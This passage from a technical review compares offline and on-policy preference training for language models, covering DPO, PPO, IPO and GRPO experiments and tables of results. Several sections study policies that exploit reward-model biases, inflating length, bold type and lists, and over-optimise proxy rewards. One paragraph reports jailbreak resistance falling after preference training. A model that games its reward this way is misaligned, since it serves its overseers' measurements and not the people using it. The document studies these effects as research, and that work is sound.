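In the nine-author dataset, the response from the higher-tier author is always labelled as preferred, so authorship still determines every label. When a judge assigns the labels instead, they depend less on authorship. The table lists the number of authors separately from how closely authorship tracks the label. Gains are averaged over each experiment's benchmarks and, for Curci and colleagues, also over the same four models.

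| Data | Authors | Labels that follow a fixed ranking of authors | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues, size rule | 2 | all | 6.2 |
| The same responses, GPT-4o labels | 2 | 80.5% | 5.7 |
| Tülu 3 pool, GPT-4o labels | many | not all | 5.8 |
| Curci and colleagues, single pairs | 2 | all | 0.4 |
| Seven models | 7 | all | 0.7 |
| Nine models in tiers | 9 | all | 1.0 |
| Judged pool | many | not all | 2.5 |

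The number of generators seems to matter little by itself. Going from two to seven added almost nothing, and the further gain with nine came with a larger difference in ability. The safety experiment by Wang and colleagues also suggests this, since pools did better than two-generator datasets but self-generated data, which has only one generator, did best.

The evidence on the link between authorship and label is mixed. In the safety experiment, the recipes that labelled by authorship did by far the worst. But in the only comparison here that changed the labels and kept the text the same (the second row of the table), GPT-4o overturned about a fifth of the labels and the policy did no better.

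These two results are compatible if the link does harm mainly when the preferred model is not reliably better at what the training is meant to improve. The size rule agreed with GPT-4o in four pairs out of five, but in the safety data, always preferring another model's response could mean preferring one refusal to another.

Geng and colleagues' safety tests of their own models partly support this. Qwen 2.5 3B resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) less well than the 1.5B model. Training the policy to prefer the 3B model's responses to the 1.5B model's lowered its average resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. The 1.5B model is more resistant than the 0.5B model, and training on that pair lowered the score only to 89.2. But Llama 3.2 3B is also more resistant than the 1B model, and preferring its responses still lowered the score to 82.0. The Tülu 3 pool lowered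 it to 79.1, so something else, perhaps the prompts that all these datasets share, also reduced safety.

Unreliable labels can't fully explain the weak results Curci and colleagues got from single pairs of generators. Qwen3 32B must be right far more often than Qwen3 0.6B in mathematics and code, yet training policies to prefer its responses barely helped. Having a judge relabel those responses, as Geng and colleagues did with theirs, would show whether always preferring the same model's responses was holding the policies back.

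## Experiments comparing fixed data with on-policy data

The policies in the pool and single-pair experiments all trained on fixed datasets. Comparing such policies with ones that train on their own fresh responses tests the last part of the account, that on-policy training avoids learning authors' habits. On-policy training usually wins these comparisons, but a better score doesn't show that the offline policy exploited style. On-policy training could also help for other reasons:

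- The policy gets feedback on a wider range of responses than the dataset contains (coverage).
- Its own responses may be better than those in the dataset, especially late in training.
- The training text stays close to what the policy would write anyway.
- New responses get fresh labels, which can correct faults that the policy has only just acquired.
- A separate reward model may rank responses more accurately than the policy's implicit reward does.

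If differences in style between authors cause the gap, offline training should perform as well as on-policy training when one author writes both responses in every pair, because authorship then can't predict the label. Several experiments happen to include such data.

### A simulated labeller and a shared loss

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) was the first careful attempt to explain the gap. Tang, Guo and colleagues used four public preference datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena votes. For each dataset, they trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters, used it to relabel the original pairs, and treated its labels as ground truth.

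The offline policies trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For on-policy training, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs and then judged pairs of fresh responses from the policy. Both kinds of policy had 770 million parameters and minimised the same loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO):

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - c\right)^2$$

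The constant $c$ is a target for the difference between the two log ratios. DPO always rewards a larger difference, while IPO penalises going past the target. Both kinds of training used the same loss, so they differed only in where the responses came from and which model labelled them. The on-policy labels were less reliable because they came from the smaller model.

A policy can often raise its score by moving further from its starting point, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy. They used the golden model to measure how often each policy's responses beat those of a strong fixed policy. Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. At the same divergence, on-policy training generally had a higher win rate than offline training, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summaries and helpfulness.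 Better tuning can't explain this gap, because the offline policies were tuned by searching over many settings, while the on-policy ones used a single fixed setting.

### Changing the offline data

To test the effect of coverage, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the on-policy runs and used them as a fixed dataset. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the on-policy run exactly. When they shuffled the pairs, the offline policy was trained on the same responses and labels but performed little better than one trained on the original dataset. A small amount of shuffling did not hurt performance, so the responses need not come from the latest policy.

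This experiment also bears on style, although Tang and colleagues did not design it to test this. The same version of the policy wrote both responses in each saved pair, so authorship could not predict the label. Shuffling the pairs did not change any stylistic bias in the labels. Offline training still fell short, so it can do badly even when there is no difference between authors to exploit. However, the order of the pairs could affect how strongly a policy learns the labeller's tastes, so the result doesn't fully rule out style as a cause.

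On Chatbot Arena, however, offline training on the shuffled pairs came close to the on-policy result. Each Chatbot Arena vote compares two different models, so the original pairs contained differences between the models that wrote them, and the shuffled pairs removed those differences. The account would predict this improvement. But the shuffled pairs also changed the coverage, which is how Tang and colleagues explain the improvement, and the gap on this dataset was fairly small to begin with.

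They next tested whether offline training does worse because the responses in its dataset are poor. The final on-policy policy generated both responses to each prompt, and the golden model labelled them. This dataset had good responses from a single source and correct labels, yet the offline policy improved only slightly on its starting point and ended up far worse than the policy that generated the data.

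Two further datasets paired responses from different stages of on-policy training. One paired the starting policy's responses with those of the policy after 800 steps, and the other paired responses from the policy after 800 and 4,000 steps. The golden model again determined the preferred response in each pair. The dataset that included the starting policy's responses worked better, and did about as well as the original pairs. Tang and colleagues conclude that the responses' closeness to the starting policy matters more than their quality or the contrast between them.

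The dataset that paired responses from two different policies outperformed the one written entirely by the final policy. If most of the harm came from differences between the models that wrote the responses, the result should have been the reverse. However, the two policies were stages of one model's training and may be much harder to tell apart than two unrelated models, so this is a weak test of that explanation.

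### Ranking well and writing badly

On-policy training may also do better because its separate preference model judges responses more accurately. That model ranked responses better than the offline policies' implicit rewards did, and later work on implicit rewards found the same. But offline policies that ranked responses more accurately did not write better ones. Offline policies ranked 60–70% of the original pairs correctly, while the on-policy ones ranked slightly fewer than half correctly but wrote better responses.

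A policy would show the same combination of good ranking and poor writing whether it had learned to recognise authors or had learned real quality differences in text unlike its own. Tang and colleagues also found that the chosen responses became less probable during training, with the largest drop under offline training, so offline policies were not simply copying those responses. This drop is possible because the loss only requires the probability of the rejected responses to fall further.

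Tang and colleagues also compared fixed and on-policy data using a different loss, fine-tuning policies on only the winning response of each pair. On-policy training still did better on two of the three datasets they tested, but not on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, training on the shuffled pairs worked about as well as on-policy training, so coverage explains the gap better here than it did with IPO.

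The gap narrowed only slowly as policies grew. On summaries and helpfulness, increasing the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters brought training on the shuffled pairs much closer to on-policy training, but narrowed the gap less for training on the original pairs.

None of these tests measured style. The golden model defined quality, so any preference for length or formatting that it had learned from the original data also counted as quality. If a policy trained on on-policy data had exploited this preference, its bias would have looked like an improvement in quality.

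### DPO against PPO on the same pairs

Two other studies from 2024 mainly compared algorithms. Xu, Fu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO in every test they ran, from dialogue to programming. Their largest PPO model, with 34 billion parameters, scored 22.4% on the CodeContest benchmark, compared with 16.4% for the earlier 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode. PPO's results depended on details such as large batches and a slowly updated reference model, so weaker implementations could have hidden its advantage. Programming suits on-policy training unusually well, because running a new program against tests can give it a correct label.

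Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, kept the preference data the same and found a much smaller gap. They trained Tülu 2 13B on five datasets, using either DPO or PPO with a reward model trained on the same pairs. The table gives the average score over six benchmark categories. The model averaged 56.8 before preference training.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
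| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

Ivison and colleagues found that PPO outscored DPO by an average of 0.7 points, but that the choice of data mattered more. With DPO, switching from HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback added 3.2 points, while switching from DPO to PPO on UltraFeedback added 1.2. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. These datasets differ in their prompts and labels as well as their responses, so not all of that range reflects the quality of the text. Rating each aspect of a response separately also mattered more than the quality of the models that wrote the responses.

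The average gap is small, but the gaps in individual skills are larger. PPO led by 2.9 points in coding and 2.3 in safety, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. PPO models were also far more likely to reason step by step on mathematics problems without being asked, a stylistic difference that probably helps them get the right answer. The comparison can't show whether DPO relied more on artefacts, because both methods learned from the same pairs and nobody measured what the policies had learned from them.

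### The same author, sampled once or repeatedly

A cleaner comparison varies only the point at which the policy writes its training responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. In their offline runs, the starting model wrote all the responses before training, while in the on-policy runs, the current policy wrote new ones at every step. They also did semi-online runs, in which the model that wrote the responses was updated only every 5, 10 or 100 steps.

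For mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and each pair had one correct and one incorrect solution. For chat, a reward model scored several responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. Lanchantin and colleagues also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The table gives accuracy on Math500 and two chat scores with GPT-4o as the judge.

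| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – |
| Updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Updated every 5 steps | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| On-policy DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| On-policy GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

On-policy DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points in mathematics and by 12 to 23 in chat. GRPO did about as well as on-policy DPO, so the algorithm made little difference when the responses were newly generated. In mathematics, updating the model every 100 steps was enough for the full benefit, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that a little shuffling did no harm.

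Differences between authors can't explain these gaps, because the starting model wrote the whole offline dataset. In mathematics, the labels didn't depend on writing style either, because the program that assigned them only compared final answers. A policy could still learn a habit that happened to accompany correct solutions in the starting model's output, but this is a much weaker shortcut than recognising a different author.

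Fresh responses and labels probably matter more in mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped any problem whose sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, because a pair needs one of each. As an on-policy model improves, it begins to solve problems it could never solve before, and those problems can then supply pairs. A dataset sampled once from the starting model has no pairs for them.

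The chat results are harder to interpret because the reward model gave higher scores to long responses, and on-policy and semi-online policies wrote longer ones as training went on. To limit this, Lanchantin and colleagues chose which version of each policy to keep based on its reward divided by response length, and both benchmarks have some controls for length and style. But on-policy training on chat lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, so the large gain in chat did not reflect a general improvement. Some of that gain could come from style that both the reward model and the judge score highly.

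### When other models' responses work better

On-policy data is not always the better choice. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds of DPO. In each round, the response pairs came either from the pool of models that wrote UltraFeedback's responses or from the model being trained, as it was at the start of that round. PairRM, a small model that compares responses, labelled the pairs from both sources. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

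| Training data | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Pool | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Pool, then pool | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Pool, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then pool | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama 3, already a finished chat model, always gained more from its own responses than from the pool. Phi-2 did better with the pool after either kind of first round, though its scores hardly changed. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, needed a first round with the pool. After that, it gained much more from its own responses than from a second round with the pool. The version trained on the pool and then on its own responses finished 14 points ahead of the version trained only on its own responses.

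Sun, Li and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A model that is far from what the labeller prefers needs varied responses to learn what good ones look like. Once it can write good responses, better text helps more than greater variety. To tell which stage a model was in, they had the labeller compare the model's responses with the pool's. Llama 3's won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. In eight of nine cases, training on whichever set of responses won more often gave the larger gain. Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B, whose responses usually lost, also did better when trained on the pool.

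The rule amounts to training on the responses the labeller prefers, so response quality, rather than style, could explain much of the pattern. One control helps to separate quality from style. Sun, Li and colleagues made another dataset for Zephyr in which Llama 3 wrote both responses in every pair. These responses were better than those in the pool but less varied.

In the first round, the Llama-written pairs raised Zephyr's win rate to 13.5%, almost the same as with Zephyr's own pairs and well below the 20.8% reached with the pool. If the main problem with a pool were that the model learns to recognise authors, pairs from a single author should have done better than the pool. Either the pool in this dataset contained few stylistic artefacts to exploit, or the benefit of its variety outweighed any harm they caused.

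The order changed after a first round of training on the pool. Zephyr then reached a length-corrected win rate of 33.3% with its own pairs, 29.3% with Llama's and 23.8% with more of the pool's. Both single-author datasets now beat the pool, as the account predicts, but Llama's responses were also of higher quality. The lead of Zephyr's own pairs over Llama's can't come from differences between authors within a pair, because each dataset has only one author. It could come from closeness to the policy, although the two datasets tied at about 37% on the win rate without length correction.

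AlpacaEval measures what a judge prefers, so a policy that exploits style may score higher on it. Zephyr's responses more than doubled in average length after the first round with the pool, and the length correction doesn't remove the influence of bold type, lists or tone. If Zephyr picked up such habits from stronger models in the pool, they could have raised its score. A gap between on-policy and fixed data, in either direction, therefore doesn't show how much style the policy learned.

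### How good the chosen response is

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen response matters most. They ran DPO on the supervised fine-tuned Tülu 3 8B model, using prompts from UltraFeedback. A reward model ranked five responses to each prompt. The table gives the model's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2, which was 12.7 before DPO.

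| Chosen / rejected | Score | Chosen / rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best / high | 33.6 | Low / worst | 25.8 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | Medium / worst | 26.7 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | High / worst | 30.9 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | Best / worst | 36.5 |

Improving the chosen response raised the score by about 11 points, while making the rejected response worse raised it by 3. In a further test, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses the same and widened the quality gap by changing only the rejected ones, which added just 0.8 to 1.4 points. Geng and colleagues, by contrast, found that the gap between the two responses drives improvement. The results may be compatible, because the benefit in Geng and colleagues' experiments levelled off once the gap was large enough.

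These results make response quality a serious alternative to style as an explanation for the advantage of on-policy training. If on-policy training produces better chosen responses over time, it should outperform training on a fixed dataset even when neither policy exploits stylistic artefacts. But Pan and colleagues did not control for the source of the responses. The best responses may have come mostly from a few strong models. If so, those models' stylistic traits became more common among the chosen responses as quality rose.

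Their theory shows why this matters. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and suppose the two responses in a pair are independent. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Its implicit reward is therefore $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$, apart from a constant for each prompt. That is also the score that the best possible classifier would use to tell chosen from rejected responses. Nothing in the formula distinguishes quality from style. In the earlier example, 80% of chosen and 30% of rejected responses had a heading. If headings are unrelated to everything else in a response, adding one raises the reward by

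$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.3} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 2.23$$

which is the exact weight found before. Pan and colleagues take the formula to mean that the chosen responses limit how good the policy can become. But the policy depends on the ratio, so it can go beyond the chosen responses in any direction that separates them from the rejected ones. The policy that wrote 81 bold headings after seeing at most three is an extreme case.

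### On-policy on one side only

Pan and colleagues also studied a mixed arrangement, in which the chosen responses stay fixed but the current policy writes the rejected ones. They show that this is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. When $\beta$ is small, every pair has a weight of about one half in the gradient, which is then roughly

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

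The second average is zero. A policy's probabilities always sum to one, so raising the probability of some responses lowers that of others, and the changes cancel when averaged over the policy's own samples. This leaves the first term, which is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning, and a smaller term that acts like a penalty on moving away from the reference model.

The experimental results are consistent with this. On UltraFeedback prompts, the mixed arrangement scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and supervised fine-tuning scored 35.8. On prompts from Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. The two methods also scored within a point of each other on the other four benchmarks.

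Sampling from the current policy does not by itself prevent a model from learning another author's habits. When the chosen responses always come from elsewhere, the policy learns to imitate them, and Sun, Yin and colleagues found that imitation passes on style very effectively. Any protection that on-policy training offers must therefore depend on the policy writing the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones.

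In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) also started from Tülu 3 8B and UltraFeedback, but replaced the chosen responses with the model's own best samples, as scored by a reward model. The trained policy's responses beat those of a policy trained on the original pairs 52.7% of the time. After a second round of training, with samples from the improved policy, they won 58.6% of the time.

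In this arrangement, the chosen response always came from the model and the rejected one from UltraFeedback, so a response's source perfectly predicted its label. The policy still improved a little. If it learned to prefer its own style, it would mostly be learning to keep writing as it already did, which may do less harm than learning a different style. But Kim and colleagues intended the change to improve the quality of the chosen responses, and their comparison can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of style.

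Adding a small amount of a model's own text can help even when most of the data comes from other sources. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of their data on-policy, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good chosen responses, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. Using 20% brought no further gain. If the style of the remaining 90% had been causing most of the problem, such a small change should not have helped this much. However, the TruthfulQA score fell by about two points with the good responses.

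### Both responses from another model

The safety experiment by Wang, Chen and colleagues lacked a control in which one other model writes both responses in every pair. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, provide one for general tasks in seven European languages. They trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO on its own responses and then on responses by a smaller model, aya-3B. In both cases, the model supplying the responses generated 64 for each prompt, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one. The rejected response was the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average.

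The table shows the change in EuroLLM's average benchmark score after training on all seven languages together. The last two columns show results for supervised fine-tuning on only the highest-scoring responses.

| Language | DPO, own pairs | DPO, aya's pairs | Fine-tuning, own | Fine-tuning, aya's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 | +1.3 | −6.3 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 | −0.9 | −3.4 |
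| English | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −6.0 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 | −2.1 | −6.4 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 | −2.7 | −7.5 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 | +5.0 | −7.4 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −10.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains require on-policy data and that the difference is due to the source of the responses rather than their quality. Their results support a weaker conclusion. With DPO, EuroLLM's own pairs produced an average gain of about 0.4 points across the seven languages, compared with 0.2 for aya's pairs, but aya's pairs did better in Danish and Italian.

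Aya-3B was also the weaker model before training, scoring lower than EuroLLM in every language and 17 points lower in Danish. Zhang and colleagues also sampled aya's responses at a much lower temperature (0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM), which makes responses to the same prompt more alike and leaves less contrast between the chosen and rejected ones. Either difference could account for a gap of this size.

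Changing the author of the responses affected fine-tuning much more than DPO. On average, fine-tuning on the model's own responses left its score unchanged, while fine-tuning on aya's lowered it by nearly 7 points. Under the log-linear model, DPO may be less affected because it learns from differences between the two responses, so traits that appear equally in both of aya's responses cancel out, while fine-tuning copies them all. Lower quality also cancels out if both responses share it. This is consistent with the idea that another author's text harms DPO most when it appears on only one side of the pairs, but the experiment has no such pairs to compare.

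These training sets were all fixed before training, but Zhang and colleagues also ran a small on-policy test on Danish tasks, with 16 responses per prompt. Offline DPO improved the score by about 0.6 points, while on-policy DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and varied more. They suggest that the policy began to exploit the reward model's errors as its own responses changed. They also cite Pan and colleagues' result that on-policy DPO reduces to fine-tuning, but that result assumes the chosen responses are fixed, so it doesn't apply when the policy generates both the chosen and rejected responses.

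Relying on an outside reward model can't be the whole explanation, because Lanchantin and colleagues also used one for chat, and on-policy training easily beat training on fixed data. The choice of tests may matter more, since the Danish tasks, such as reading comprehension and general knowledge, mostly have fixed answers, whereas a judge scored the chat responses. Lanchantin and colleagues' chat policy gained 31 points on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as the judge but lost 12 on Math500, so the same on-policy training can appear to help or hurt depending on the benchmark.

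## Evidence that on-policy training also exploits style

On-policy RLHF can still learn style, contrary to the account's last claim, because a reward model trained on biased pairs can pass their style on to a policy that trains only on its own responses.

### How the style spreads

Suppose the reward model has learned to give higher scores to responses with bold type. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, and a few happen to contain bold type. These score higher than equally good responses without it, so the update makes bold type more likely. The next batch contains more of it, and the cycle repeats.

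In on-policy training, the signal favouring a style can grow as the style becomes more common. Suppose the policy uses bold type in 5% of its responses and writes five per prompt, and training pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest. If the reward model always ranks bold above plain, a prompt produces a pair that favours bold type whenever its five responses include both kinds. That happens for 23% of prompts at first, and for 83% once the policy uses bold type in 30% of its responses. In a dataset sampled once from the starting policy, the share would stay at 23%.

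On-policy training cannot reward a stylistic habit that the policy never shows, whereas offline training can teach the habit directly from another model's text. However, if the policy shows the habit even occasionally, on-policy training can amplify it.

### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced RLHF's tendency to make answers longer mainly to the reward model. Researchers had long noticed this tendency but mostly dismissed it as a quirk of PPO. Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT answers compared by people, Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes, and synthetic dialogues from RLCD. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band.

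| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| After DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |
| After PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| PPO's reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the reward gain came from writing longer answers. About 2% came from other changes, but this is a rough estimate because the answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, other changes accounted for 15% of the gain.

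The longer answer won only slightly more than half of the WebGPT pairs, yet the reward model's scores correlated closely with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had low confidence on most pairs, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. A few easy pairs may therefore have strongly influenced the reward models. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness instead, its scores fell slightly with length and PPO did not make answers longer, so whether PPO lengthens answers depends on the reward.

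Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Policies trained this way beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of simulated comparisons on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for ordinary PPO. The simulated judges' preference for longer answers can't fully explain these results, because the longest of eight answers won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. They suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding, so the policy had to write more descriptive answers. If so, part of the extra length was useful rather than an artefact.

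In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, PPO lengthened answers more than DPO did on all three datasets. Both methods started from the same preferences, but the experiments did not match how far each policy moved from its starting point, so PPO may have optimised its policy further. The datasets also don't test whether a policy learns to recognise different models, since people wrote the Stack Exchange answers. Even so, PPO clearly did not prevent the policy from exploiting length.

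### Bold type, lists and emojis

The problem extends beyond length. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied seven features: length, bold type, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative opening such as "Sure". In Chatbot Arena votes, the responses people preferred were longer and more often had bold type, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative openings. GPT-4 usually favoured these features more strongly than people did, and also favoured emojis and links.

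Better models may use more formatting, so these patterns don't prove a preference for the formatting itself. Zhang and colleagues ran a stricter test on GPT-4 and six open preference models, though not on people. They took responses with a given feature, removed only that feature, and compared the two versions. GPT-4 preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, with emojis 86.75% and with a list 75.75%. Five of the six open models preferred bold type at least 77.5% of the time. The exception was Zephyr, a DPO-trained model whose implicit reward favoured bold type only 37.5% of the time. Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback, where formatting differed less between chosen and rejected responses, so the data may explain its result better than the training method does.

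Very little biased data is enough to teach a reward model to prefer bold type or lists. Zhang and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback pair containing either feature, then added pairs that were identical except that the chosen response had the feature. With no added pairs, the reward model preferred lists 51% of the time. Adding 0.14% biased pairs raised this to 71.5%, and 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold type, adding 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

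The log-linear model may explain why so few pairs are enough. The planted pairs have no difference in quality that could explain the label, and the rest of the data has no bold type or lists to counter them. The ties that Moya and colleagues added also differed only in style, but their labels were random. The same number of biased pairs would probably have less effect in an ordinary dataset, where responses with headings or lists are sometimes rejected.

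Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, so it shows what the reward model favours before any policy training. With a reward model biased towards bold type and lists, increasing $n$ raised the share of selected responses with bold type from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

### Training offline and on-policy with one biased reward model

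Zhang and colleagues then used that reward model to train the same fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model in three ways. For offline DPO, the starting model wrote five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, and the best and worst formed a pair. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds and sampled new responses from the latest policy in each. PPO sampled new responses throughout training. The table gives the percentage of responses with each feature, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and accuracy on GSM8K.

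| Training | Bold type | Lists | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 |

Both on-policy methods increased the use of bold type far more than offline DPO did, although the starting model hardly used it. The PPO model ended up using lists only slightly more than the offline DPO model. These results are direct evidence against the claim that on-policy RLHF avoids learning style.

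It is weaker evidence that on-policy training is worse than offline training. Iterative DPO replaced its reference model after every round, which loosened the limit on how far the policy could move. If each round reached its optimum for a reward $r$, the policy after $k$ rounds would be

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(k\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Three rounds therefore have the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by three. After one round on a third of the prompts, iterative DPO was about as biased as offline DPO trained on all of them, so most of the difference arose in the later rounds. Those rounds used both fresh responses and a new reference model, and either could have caused the difference. PPO's KL coefficient also started at 0.01, while DPO's was 0.1, although the two aren't directly comparable because DPO learns only which response won.

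The offline data also came from the starting model, not from a pool of other models. The experiment therefore compares fixed responses with fresh ones, using the same biased reward model for both. It doesn't show whether offline DPO on the original UltraFeedback pairs would have exploited style to a greater or lesser extent.

The win rates rose along with the formatting, and AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4, strongly favoured bold type in the stricter test. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 3.6 points with iterative DPO and fell by 3.3 with PPO, so mathematical accuracy did not consistently rise or fall as formatting increased.

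Nobody appears to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that trains one policy offline and another on-policy on the same biased pairs and measures their style directly. Recent work covers parts of the question. *BA-DPO* (2026) measured only offline training, on human-labelled pairs, and found that DPO made answers 96 tokens longer for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 68 tokens longer for an 8-billion-parameter one. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tracks how the features of a model's responses drift during iterative DPO, but it runs the on-policy rounds after an initial DPO stage, not as an alternative to it.

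### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

A policy can also exploit a reward defined only by its own probabilities. The standard account of over-optimisation comes from RLHF. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and trained a second reward model on its labels. Optimising too hard against the second model can lower the gold score even as the second model's score keeps rising.

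Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts, using seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as policies moved away from the reference model, much as Tang and colleagues found. A formula from RLHF fitted them well:

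$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data, and the peak comes where $\log d = a/b - 1$. Policies with loose KL limits often did best after only a quarter of the training data. IPO and larger models were less prone to the decline.

These results show that over-optimisation occurs even without a separate reward model, but a falling win rate is not necessarily due to style. Length is the only style feature that Rafailov and colleagues measured. It correlated most strongly with the implicit reward in the smallest model, which supports the idea that small policies rely more on surface features. That could help explain why single pairs of generators worked for a 7B model but not for a 1B one. But when Rafailov and colleagues added the length penalty from Park and colleagues, win rates still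 peaked and fell. Part of the decline must therefore have another cause, and they point to the DPO loss, which leaves the probability of responses outside the dataset largely uncontrolled.

### Correcting the reward model

Developers can at least correct a separate reward model before it trains a policy. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) do this in *RRM* by borrowing responses from other prompts. For each original pair, they take the chosen and rejected responses to two unrelated prompts, four in all. They label each on-topic response as better than each borrowed one, which gives eight new pairs, and label the six possible pairs of borrowed responses as ties.

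In the running example, 80% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones have a heading, so headings predict the label with 75% accuracy. Across the eight new pairs, the on-topic winners and borrowed losers use headings equally often. Adding these pairs to the original reduces the average gap in heading use from 50 percentage points to about 6 (50/9), and the accuracy to 53%. The method doesn't require a list of artefacts. Liu and colleagues also kept only the new examples on which an ordinary reward model's prediction was clearly wrong or uncertain, much as Moya and colleagues selected ties.

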